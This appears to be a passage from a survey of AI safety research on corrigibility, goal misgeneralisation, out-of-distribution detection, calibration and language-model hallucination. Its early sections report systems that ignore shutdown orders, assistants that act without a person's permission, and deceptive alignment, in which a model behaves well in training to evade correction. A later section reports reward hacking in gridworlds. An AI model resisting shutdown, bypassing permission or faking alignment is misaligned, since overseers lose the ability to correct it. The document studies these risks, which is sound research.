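*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders, some of them mistaken. If its model of the person is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. As it learns what the person wants, it has less reason to obey and does so less often, until it follows only the orders that are right. Similarly, in learning to defer, a model handles the cases on which people do worse than it does.

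A machine that is uncertain about its objective may still reject correction if its model of human preferences is wrong. Suppose a car's model of its passenger includes only how much she likes speed, and she can order it to go slow, medium or fast. Under that model, fast is best if she likes speed and slow is best if she dislikes it. Medium is never best, so the car never obeys that order, even if she gave it because the road is icy.

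In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models were missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommended including too many features rather than too few. They also suggested that a robot obey every order for a trial period and keep obeying afterward if its model doesn't fit the orders.

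A single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. In an example from Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which case applies. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it evaluates the −50 as +54. This faulty system is still uncertain about what the person wants, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it values shutting down at 0.

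The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the rest of the game can add. If the designers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, and the average payoff is 0.9. This still fails if the faulty system can find a route on which the button doesn't work. Carey argued that a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has gone wrong, so it should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small verified module.

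A LessWrong forum article about "fully updated deference" makes a more general objection. If human behaviour reveals what people want, a capable system will eventually learn all it can from that behaviour and have no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can pursue the objective later. Making human behaviour less informative doesn't solve the problem, because the system can look for an outcome that suits all the remaining possibilities. For example, if it can't tell whether people want paperclips or staples, it might fill half the universe with each.

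This is harmless if the system has learned the right objective. But if the right objective was never among its candidates, it may become just as certain of a wrong one, and people's protests will no longer change its estimate. According to a reply on the Alignment Forum, fully updated deference is not a strong argument against using objective uncertainty, though the approach may have other serious difficulties. A system may well stay uncertain for a long time and accept useful corrections meanwhile, but its deference can't be the last safeguard, because it depends on the beliefs that people may need to correct.

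Learning from a person's behaviour can also stop before the robot has identified the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that this can happen even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose two goals are equally likely. The first requires going left, and the second is served equally well by going left or up. When a person with the first goal goes left, the robot's probability for that goal rises only from one half to two thirds. If the same actions were best for both goals, the probability would not rise at all.

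### People who know less than the machine

The off-switch game assumes that the person has all the relevant information the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which operating system version the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

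| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth $(-1+5)/4=1$ on average. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. The person then knows that a request means the assistant has the newer code, and the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$. So an assistant can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

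The assistant can safely defer every time if it can tell the person everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues proved that two partial remedies, giving the person more information and allowing limited communication, can each make the assistant defer less often. Within the model, these changes never reduce the expected payoff. But in practice, an assistant that has good reasons to act without asking may be hard to distinguish from one that has the wrong goal.

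### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

All these proposals assume that designers can build a system with explicit beliefs about its objective. In deep learning, developers instead choose a reward to train on, and training produces a network whose behaviour earned that reward. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that such a network might itself search for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective might differ from the one it was trained on.

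Suppose an agent is trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. If the agent has learned the second objective, then in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it will still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the door.

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with the gap between the objective a system is trained on and the one it learns. An uncertainty score may miss this gap, because the agent's predictions can all be correct. For example, an agent trained to reach doors that are all red may learn to seek red objects instead. If the door is then blue and another object is red, the agent may recognise the red object, predict correctly how to reach it and be confident about every step. The blue door might raise the score because its colour is unfamiliar, but that would not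 reveal the mistaken goal.

They also described a more speculative danger, which they called deceptive alignment. A sufficiently advanced system with the wrong objective might behave well during training so that the developers would not change it, then pursue its own objective afterwards. To do this, it would have to recognise when its inputs no longer came from training. The ability to detect distributional shift, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had recommended for safety, would help such a system evade correction.

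Hubinger and colleagues did not expect systems of 2019 to show dangerous forms of learned optimisation. A simpler failure, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, was easy to produce. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their CoinRun agents usually ran past the coin when it was moved from its normal place, as agents did in Plaut's later experiment. In another experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. The reward had been correct throughout training, but agents could earn it by pursuing either the colour or the shape.

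*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested whether uncertainty would reveal the problem. As in one of Plaut's tests, a CoinRun agent could ask an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take, and this improved its results. But it seldom asked when it reached the coin in the middle of the level, where its goal differed from the intended one. It asked most often at the far wall, after it had passed the coin and too late to prevent the mistake. In an environment where mistakes are harder to recover from, that delay could matter a great deal.

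Changing the training data is a more direct remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Developers can do this only if they think of the ambiguity in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies cases where levels that separate the two goals are very rare in training but common in use. Minimax regret minimises the largest gap, on any level, between the reward the agent gets and the reward it could have got. An agent that runs past the coin has a large gap on that level, however rare the level is. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, instead let the agent keep learning in the changed levels without any information about reward.

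*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even a system trained on labels that are always correct may learn to predict the label a human engineer would give instead of the correct one. The two labels match in training but can differ on inputs that would deceive the engineer.

Evidence that the goal is wrong may not help either if the system hasn't learned to use it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert who knew the order. When they replaced the expert with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and kept incurring penalties, although the agent could observe its own score.

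A model can wrongly learn to treat asking questions as a goal in itself. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. They then gave it expressions with no unknowns. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering, even when no information was missing.

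## What experiments showed by the end of 2019

An AI system needs a score that rises when its model is likely to be wrong if it is to decide when to refer a hospital scan to a doctor, alert a car's driver or ask a robot's owner for help. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers tested whether neural networks could produce such a score. They mostly used public image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and the much larger ImageNet.

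### A simple score that was hard to beat

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the candidate that takes the least computation, the highest softmax probability. It was misleading as a probability, since their digit classifier's confidence averaged 86 percent when it made a mistake. But it worked well for ranking predictions, because a correctly classified digit had higher confidence than a misclassified one 97 percent of the time. The figure was 93 percent for CIFAR-10, 87 percent for CIFAR-100 and 82 percent for a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive.

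The same confidence score could also be used to detect many unfamiliar inputs. It was higher for a CIFAR-10 photograph than for a picture of an unrelated scene 95 percent of the time, and higher for a newsgroup post on a familiar topic than for one on an unseen topic 75 percent of the time.

Even a very good ranking can produce many false alarms when errors are rare. The digit classifier got only 1.7 percent of digits wrong. Averaged over different alarm thresholds, about 48 percent of the digits flagged for low confidence were errors. That is far better than the 1.7 percent expected from random alarms, but more than half the alarms were still false.

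Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the score as a baseline. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported much better results with a method called ODIN, which rescales the raw scores and slightly alters each image in the direction that raises confidence. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the share of foreign images that were also accepted fell from 34.7 to 4.3 percent. Hein and colleagues pointed out that ODIN used different settings for each foreign dataset in this comparison. This is a weakness because a developer can't tune a detector to inputs that nobody has foreseen.

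Researchers still use the 2016 softmax score as a reference point, as in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four ways of training a classifier and found that the ordinary logarithmic penalty gave the most consistent detection. But results vary widely with the subject of the images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested networks that were each trained on one kind of image. The softmax score ranked familiar images above foreign ones 98 percent of the time for a network trained on colon images, but only 56 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, for one trained on rocks. A score based on distance from the training features reached 78 percent for the rock network.

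### Correcting overconfidence with one number

Older neural networks had been fairly well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) reported that calibration got worse when networks were made deeper or wider, when they were trained with batch normalisation, a technique that speeds up training, and when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was reduced. The paper did not claim to prove what caused the overconfidence, but it offered a plausible explanation. After a large network has learned to classify nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower the logarithmic penalty used in training by becoming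 more confident. Raising the probability of the right label from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts that penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. In one training run, the network's probability estimates for new images got worse even as it classified more of them correctly, with the penalty rising while the error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent.

Temperature scaling corrects this after training. It replaces the confidence with

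$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}},$$

and the developers choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest average penalty on held-out examples. A computer can find it in a fraction of a second.

This correction cut the 110-layer network's expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. For a large ImageNet network, the error fell from 5.5 to 1.9 percent. A more flexible correction, with a whole matrix of adjustable numbers, fitted the held-out examples too closely and raised the CIFAR-100 calibration error to 25.5 percent. Guo and colleagues concluded that one number could largely describe the networks' overconfidence.

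Adjusting the single number $T$ changes the model's confidence but leaves every label as it was. With only two classes, it also leaves the order of inputs by confidence unchanged, so a hospital that refers the least confident fifth of its scans would refer the same ones as before. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the held-out examples and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. If the developers of the dog website choose $T$ using summer photographs, the method doesn't adjust it for winter ones.

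### Confidence far from the data

Temperature scaling also can't prevent the growing confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Their theorem relies on a scaled-up image eventually staying inside one of the network's linear regions. It does so because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. From then on, the gap between the top two scores keeps growing.

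If the gap between the logits of two breeds is $0.5\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the factor by which we multiply the pixel values, then at $\alpha = 10$ the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3 percent. Setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence to 92.4 percent, but at $\alpha = 20$ it returns to 99.3 percent. At any fixed temperature, a large enough $\alpha$ produces the same high confidence. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because these inputs have high confidence.

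The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values are limited, so Hein and colleagues tested whether the construction in its proof could still produce valid images that fool the networks. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9 percent confident, which typically took a factor of only 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. Across four datasets, the networks were still more than 95 percent confident on between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the resulting images.

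One proposed remedy for overconfidence on unfamiliar images was to train on noise as well as photographs. For each noise image, the training procedure searched nearby for the version with the highest confidence, then pushed the network towards equal probabilities for all classes. This worked well for some unfamiliar images and hardly at all for others. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, the share of house-number images accepted fell from 78 to 12 percent. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, it fell only from 71.5 to 71.1 percent. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall. Scaling up an input could still produce near-certainty, but the factor typically needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

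### Generative models that preferred the wrong images

A classifier estimates which label fits an image but not how likely the image itself is. A generative model estimates that likelihood, so it seemed a natural way to screen inputs. Developers could train one on the same photographs as the classifier and have the system refuse any input with a low likelihood. Researchers had suggested this since 1994.

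*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that using likelihood to detect unfamiliar data could fail completely. The researchers trained a model called Glow on one dataset and measured the likelihood it gave to another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
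|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A colour image of this size has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.07 bits in each adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model trained on dogs, trucks and ships typically gave a picture of a house number a likelihood around $2^{3300}$ times that of a new picture of a dog, truck or ship. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern. Averaging several models had helped classifiers, but averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference.

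The explanation has to do with the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. For one pixel value, the expected difference in log-likelihood between foreign data $q$ and training data $p^*$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{d^2 \log p}{dx^2}\,\big(\sigma_q^2 - \sigma_{p^*}^2\big).$$

Near the peak of a bell curve the second derivative is negative. If the foreign data have a smaller variance than the training data, the difference in variance is also negative, so the product is positive and the foreign data get the higher likelihood. For example, if the training values follow a bell curve with variance 1 and the foreign values have the same mean and variance 0.5, the foreign data's log-likelihood is higher by $\tfrac12 \times (-1) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ nats per value, or 768 nats over the whole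 image. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that the house numbers "sit inside of" the CIFAR-10 distribution. They confirmed the effect by making images greyer, which raised their likelihood. A car that used likelihood to detect unfamiliar scenes might therefore treat a foggy road as more familiar than a clear one.

Many repairs followed, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several, including likelihood ratios, an ensemble statistic and corrections for image complexity. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each image before measuring its likelihood, and perturbs it more if it is less similar to a stored set of familiar images. This restores the expected order. But the order stays correct even when the generative model receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that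 the improvement comes mostly from the comparison with the stored images.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proved that likelihood is the best possible score if foreign inputs are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. House numbers are not spread that way. Li and colleagues give an example with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data from one centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and +2 the same likelihood, and ranks a familiar point above a foreign one 86 percent of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives larger numbers a lower likelihood and ranks the pair correctly 92 percent of the time. So improving a generative model can make it a worse detector, and nobody can choose the best model for detection without knowing something about the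 foreign data.

### Calibration as the data change

These experiments mostly compared familiar inputs with completely foreign ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google and DeepMind studied the gradual changes in between. Their 2019 paper, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distributional shift. They wrote that a model would ideally become less confident as its accuracy fell, so that its calibration stayed the same.

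They compared seven methods: the ordinary softmax output, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference that applied only to the network's last layer. The tests covered several kinds of data:

- For handwritten digits, they rotated or shifted the images by increasing amounts.
- For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths, which made 80 altered versions of each test set.
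- For newsgroup posts, they trained on ten topics and tested on the other ten, and on sentences from an unrelated collection.
- For online advertisements, they used 37 million records and replaced some of the entries with random ones.

All the methods got worse as the shift increased. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percent, over the 80 altered versions of each image set. The "bad case" is the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

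| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, bad case | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
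| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Good calibration on ordinary test data did not predict good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling did well on the original images and under mild corruption, but its error grew quickly as the corruption became stronger. On the advertising data, it was worse than no correction at all, with a median error of 11.3 percent compared with 9.7 percent. If a system answers whenever its confidence is at least 80 percent but is overconfident by 18 points at that level, only 62 percent of its least confident answers are right. A check on ordinary test data before release would not have revealed this overconfidence to the developers.

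Ensembles had the clearest advantage under severe shift. On moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout was about as well calibrated. To test whether ensembles did better simply because ten networks have more weights than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network. Its calibration under medium and strong shift did not improve. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but still needed five times as much storage as one network and five times as much computation to train and run.

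Ensembles did not do best on every measure. On the advertising data they made the best predictions overall at most levels of shift, but their median calibration error was 10.0 percent, slightly higher than the ordinary network's and higher than dropout's 8.5 percent. On the digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on normal images but the best under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet or the text data, and warned that rankings on digits, the data many earlier papers had relied on, did not carry over to other datasets.

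The experiments also provided further evidence that calibration under shift and detecting inputs unlike the training data are separate abilities. On images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 networks with temperature scaling made more uncertain predictions than networks using any other method, but they were far from the best calibrated on corrupted photographs.

The hardest test used DNA sequences. The networks learned to recognise 10 classes of bacteria and then received sequences from those classes and 60 others. Ensembles did best again, but even among predictions with at least 90 percent confidence, fewer than 65 percent were correct.

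Lakshminarayanan, who helped invent deep ensembles, co-wrote the paper, but later work supports the result. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), deep ensembles again had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods tested. On normal CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble was 95.2 percent accurate with a calibration error of 0.7 percent. Under the strongest corruption, its accuracy fell to 57.5 percent and its calibration error rose to 20.6 percent. The average entropy of its predictions rose from 0.14 to 0.59, which means they became much less certain, but not by enough to match the loss of accuracy.

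Temperature scaling has worked no better on newer models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pre-trained models on satellite images with artificial clouds. Under heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped partially. Replacing the output layer with one based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

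*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the calibration of current image models stays much steadier under shift than that of older networks, and that it even improved on a newly collected version of ImageNet. Calibration can improve even if a model doesn't detect the shift. For example, a model that is 88 percent accurate but 80 percent confident on average is underconfident by 8 points. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80 percent and its confidence stays the same, the average gap disappears.

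Underconfidence may also explain some of the conflicting evidence about ensembles. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites work in which ensembles were no better calibrated than their members. Averaging tends to lower confidence and raise accuracy, which corrects overconfident networks but can make well-calibrated ones underconfident.

### Agents in a changed world

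An agent that acts in a changed environment can do harm before anyone looks at its predictions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into small computer games, one of which tested distributional shift. The agent had to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over a lake of lava. It trained on a single map, then was tested with the bridge one square higher or lower. Training on many maps would have made the test easy, but the new map would no longer have been a real shift.

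DeepMind researchers tested two standard learning algorithms: Rainbow, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and A2C, which adjusts the agent's behaviour more directly. The agent lost one point per step and gained 50 for reaching the goal. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points on the changed maps and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents went straight into the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

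Neither algorithm could signal uncertainty, and Leike and colleagues suggested better uncertainty estimates as one possible remedy, along with watching for the lava while moving or planning a route that stays far from it. But the scoring gave no credit for caution alone. An agent that recognised the change and stayed still for all 100 steps would have scored −100, worse than either algorithm's average. The game had no person to ask for help, so it tested whether an agent could still perform well rather than whether it could recognise that it might perform badly.

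*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on the same games. Without further training, they got strongly negative scores on the lava task. With reinforcement learning, their scores rose steadily in both training and validation, the clearest success among the games. In another game, several models learned to walk into water, apparently treating it as the goal because both end the episode. A short episode ending in the water lost fewer points than a long, aimless walk.

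### Whether a classifier can recognise what it never learned

Safety engineers still consider it important to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that safety claims about an autonomous system hold only under the operating conditions its designers specified. Detection is supposed to show when the system has left those conditions.

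Li and colleagues, who doubt that a classifier can recognize kinds of images it wasn't trained on, trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network's internal features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A score based on the distance between features ranked dogs as less familiar than images of the trained classes only 54 percent of the time.

They then estimated how much a better score could achieve by training a simple classifier on the network's features for images labeled as familiar or foreign. Real detectors don't have those labels. Even with them, the classifier made mistakes because the features lacked some of the information needed to separate the two groups. Features from larger networks led to fewer mistakes, but the error was still above 5 percent on the hardest ImageNet comparison for a very large network trained on images from across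 the internet.

Real detectors did considerably worse than this ideal one, largely because they can't identify which features matter. Keeping only the features most useful for one foreign dataset improved the distance score by more than 10 points on average, but the same selection made detection worse on others.

Adding an "other" class to a classifier has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "other" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

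Some apparent failures come from flaws in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a class from the training data. Detectors seemed to rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones only 33 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The figure rose to 91 percent after the researchers corrected the mistake. They consider their finding compatible with Li and colleagues' argument because they also found a gap between real detectors and an ideal one.

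Li and colleagues recommend deciding first which changes a system should cope with, such as a scanner at a new hospital, and which it should report, such as a disease absent from its training data.

Their argument is weaker against using uncertainty to predict a model's own mistakes on familiar kinds of input, where uncertainty about which label applies is what matters. Predicting these mistakes can require different methods from detecting unfamiliar kinds of input. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did relatively poorly at flagging a model's own errors. A hospital that chose its referral score by how well it detected unrelated images might therefore refer the wrong scans.

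## Language models and the same expectation, 2020–2026

When language models became the leading AI systems after 2020, the 2015–2019 hope that AI systems would report their own uncertainty looked easier to fulfil. A classifier of dog breeds can't report that a photograph shows a cat, because every label on its list is a breed, but a language model answers in ordinary text and can write "I don't know" or "this looks like a cat". It could express its doubts in words that any user would understand, without dropout passes or ensembles, but getting models to do so when they should has been difficult.

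### Calibration as an aid to human monitors

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also co-wrote a new research agenda five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divided the field into robustness (withstanding unusual events and attacks), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (building models that represent human values and pursue them safely) and external safety (for example, using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks). Anomaly detection and calibration came under monitoring.

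Amodei and colleagues had wanted models to act cautiously or ask for help when they detected a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues focused more on the people in charge, who need to know when to trust a model and when to override it. Otherwise, they warned, people may "cede too much control". An anomaly detector would alert operators to a hazard and could also switch the system to a fail-safe policy. It might also catch deliberate misuse, since people who misuse a system have a reason to try new methods. But detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise as unusual.

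It makes sense to separate calibration from alignment, because a well-calibrated model can still pursue the wrong goal. In its 2016 agenda, MIRI treated unclear labels and unclear values as one problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that future systems could communicate uncertainty in language, for example by giving an event a 60 percent chance if another event occurs and 25 percent if it doesn't. They also wanted models to attach calibrated confidence to whole paragraphs they wrote. They listed honesty alongside calibration because the language models of the time often produced fluent but entirely made-up explanations.

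### What uncertainty means for a written answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, softmax gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

A language model's token probabilities give the probability that it will produce an exact wording, which is different from the probability that the answer is true. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model would write "Paris" 50 percent of the time, "It's Paris" 30 percent and "The capital is Paris" 15 percent. No wording has a probability above 50 percent, although 95 percent of the replies give the same answer. Token probabilities are easier to interpret in multiple-choice tests, where the whole answer is one letter.

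Another method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without the relevant knowledge often gives incompatible answers on different attempts. In one example, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Like ensemble disagreement, this method can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

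The generated text can also include a statement of confidence, either as a number or as a phrase such as "I think". Ordinary users see only this one of the signals, but it need not match the token probabilities or the agreement between answers. For example, a model could write "definitely" before a person's birthday and then give a different date on the next attempt.

### Calibration before and after post-training

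Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues, including Amodei and Olah, studied whether models could judge their own answers. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers.

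Plaut points out that the calibration finding applies only to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, which usually includes reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for good responses. In 2023, OpenAI published plots showing that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

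A likely reason is that the two stages reward different things. Suppose the evidence in the training data gives answer A a 60 percent chance of being right and answer B a 40 percent chance. In pretraining, the model minimizes its average logarithmic penalty by giving A a probability of 0.6. If the model gets one point for each right answer, choosing A 60 percent of the time scores $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ on average, while always choosing A scores 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although the evidence for A is no stronger.

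Plaut and his co-authors tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Chat models were poorly calibrated regardless of ability. But in both chat and base models, the highest token probability helped predict whether an answer was right, and it did so better in more capable models. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found the same combination of poor calibration and useful prediction in image classifiers in 2016. Developers who can see the probabilities, unlike users who read only the text, could still use them to decide which answers to send to a person.

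### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining creates hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, and that the way developers test models makes them persist.

Most people's birthdays appear rarely or never in the training data, and no pattern would let a model work them out. For a birthday it has never seen, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. That is a reasonable measure of uncertainty, but when the model generates text, it picks one date, which is almost certain to be wrong.

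To make this general, Kalai and colleagues used the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. They proved that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of generated statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and false statements. The term $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible false ones, which is tiny for birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the distribution of the training text, a weak form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. If the classifier can only guess which birthdays are real, its error rate is one half, and the bound on false statements is close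 to 100 percent. They also showed that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue, contrary to some other researchers, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Post-training could teach models to do this, but most tests discourage it by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

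They proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should abstain, while one that is 90 percent sure can expect $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$ and should answer. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $d = 1 - t$. What Kalai and colleagues added was the proposal to state the penalty in the question and to change the main tests this way, instead of creating more special tests for hallucination.

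OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, though it made almost three times as many errors as the newer model. Even so, the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

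*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested how this kind of scoring affects a simple safeguard. Four models answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, and each abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about one percentage point.

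| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

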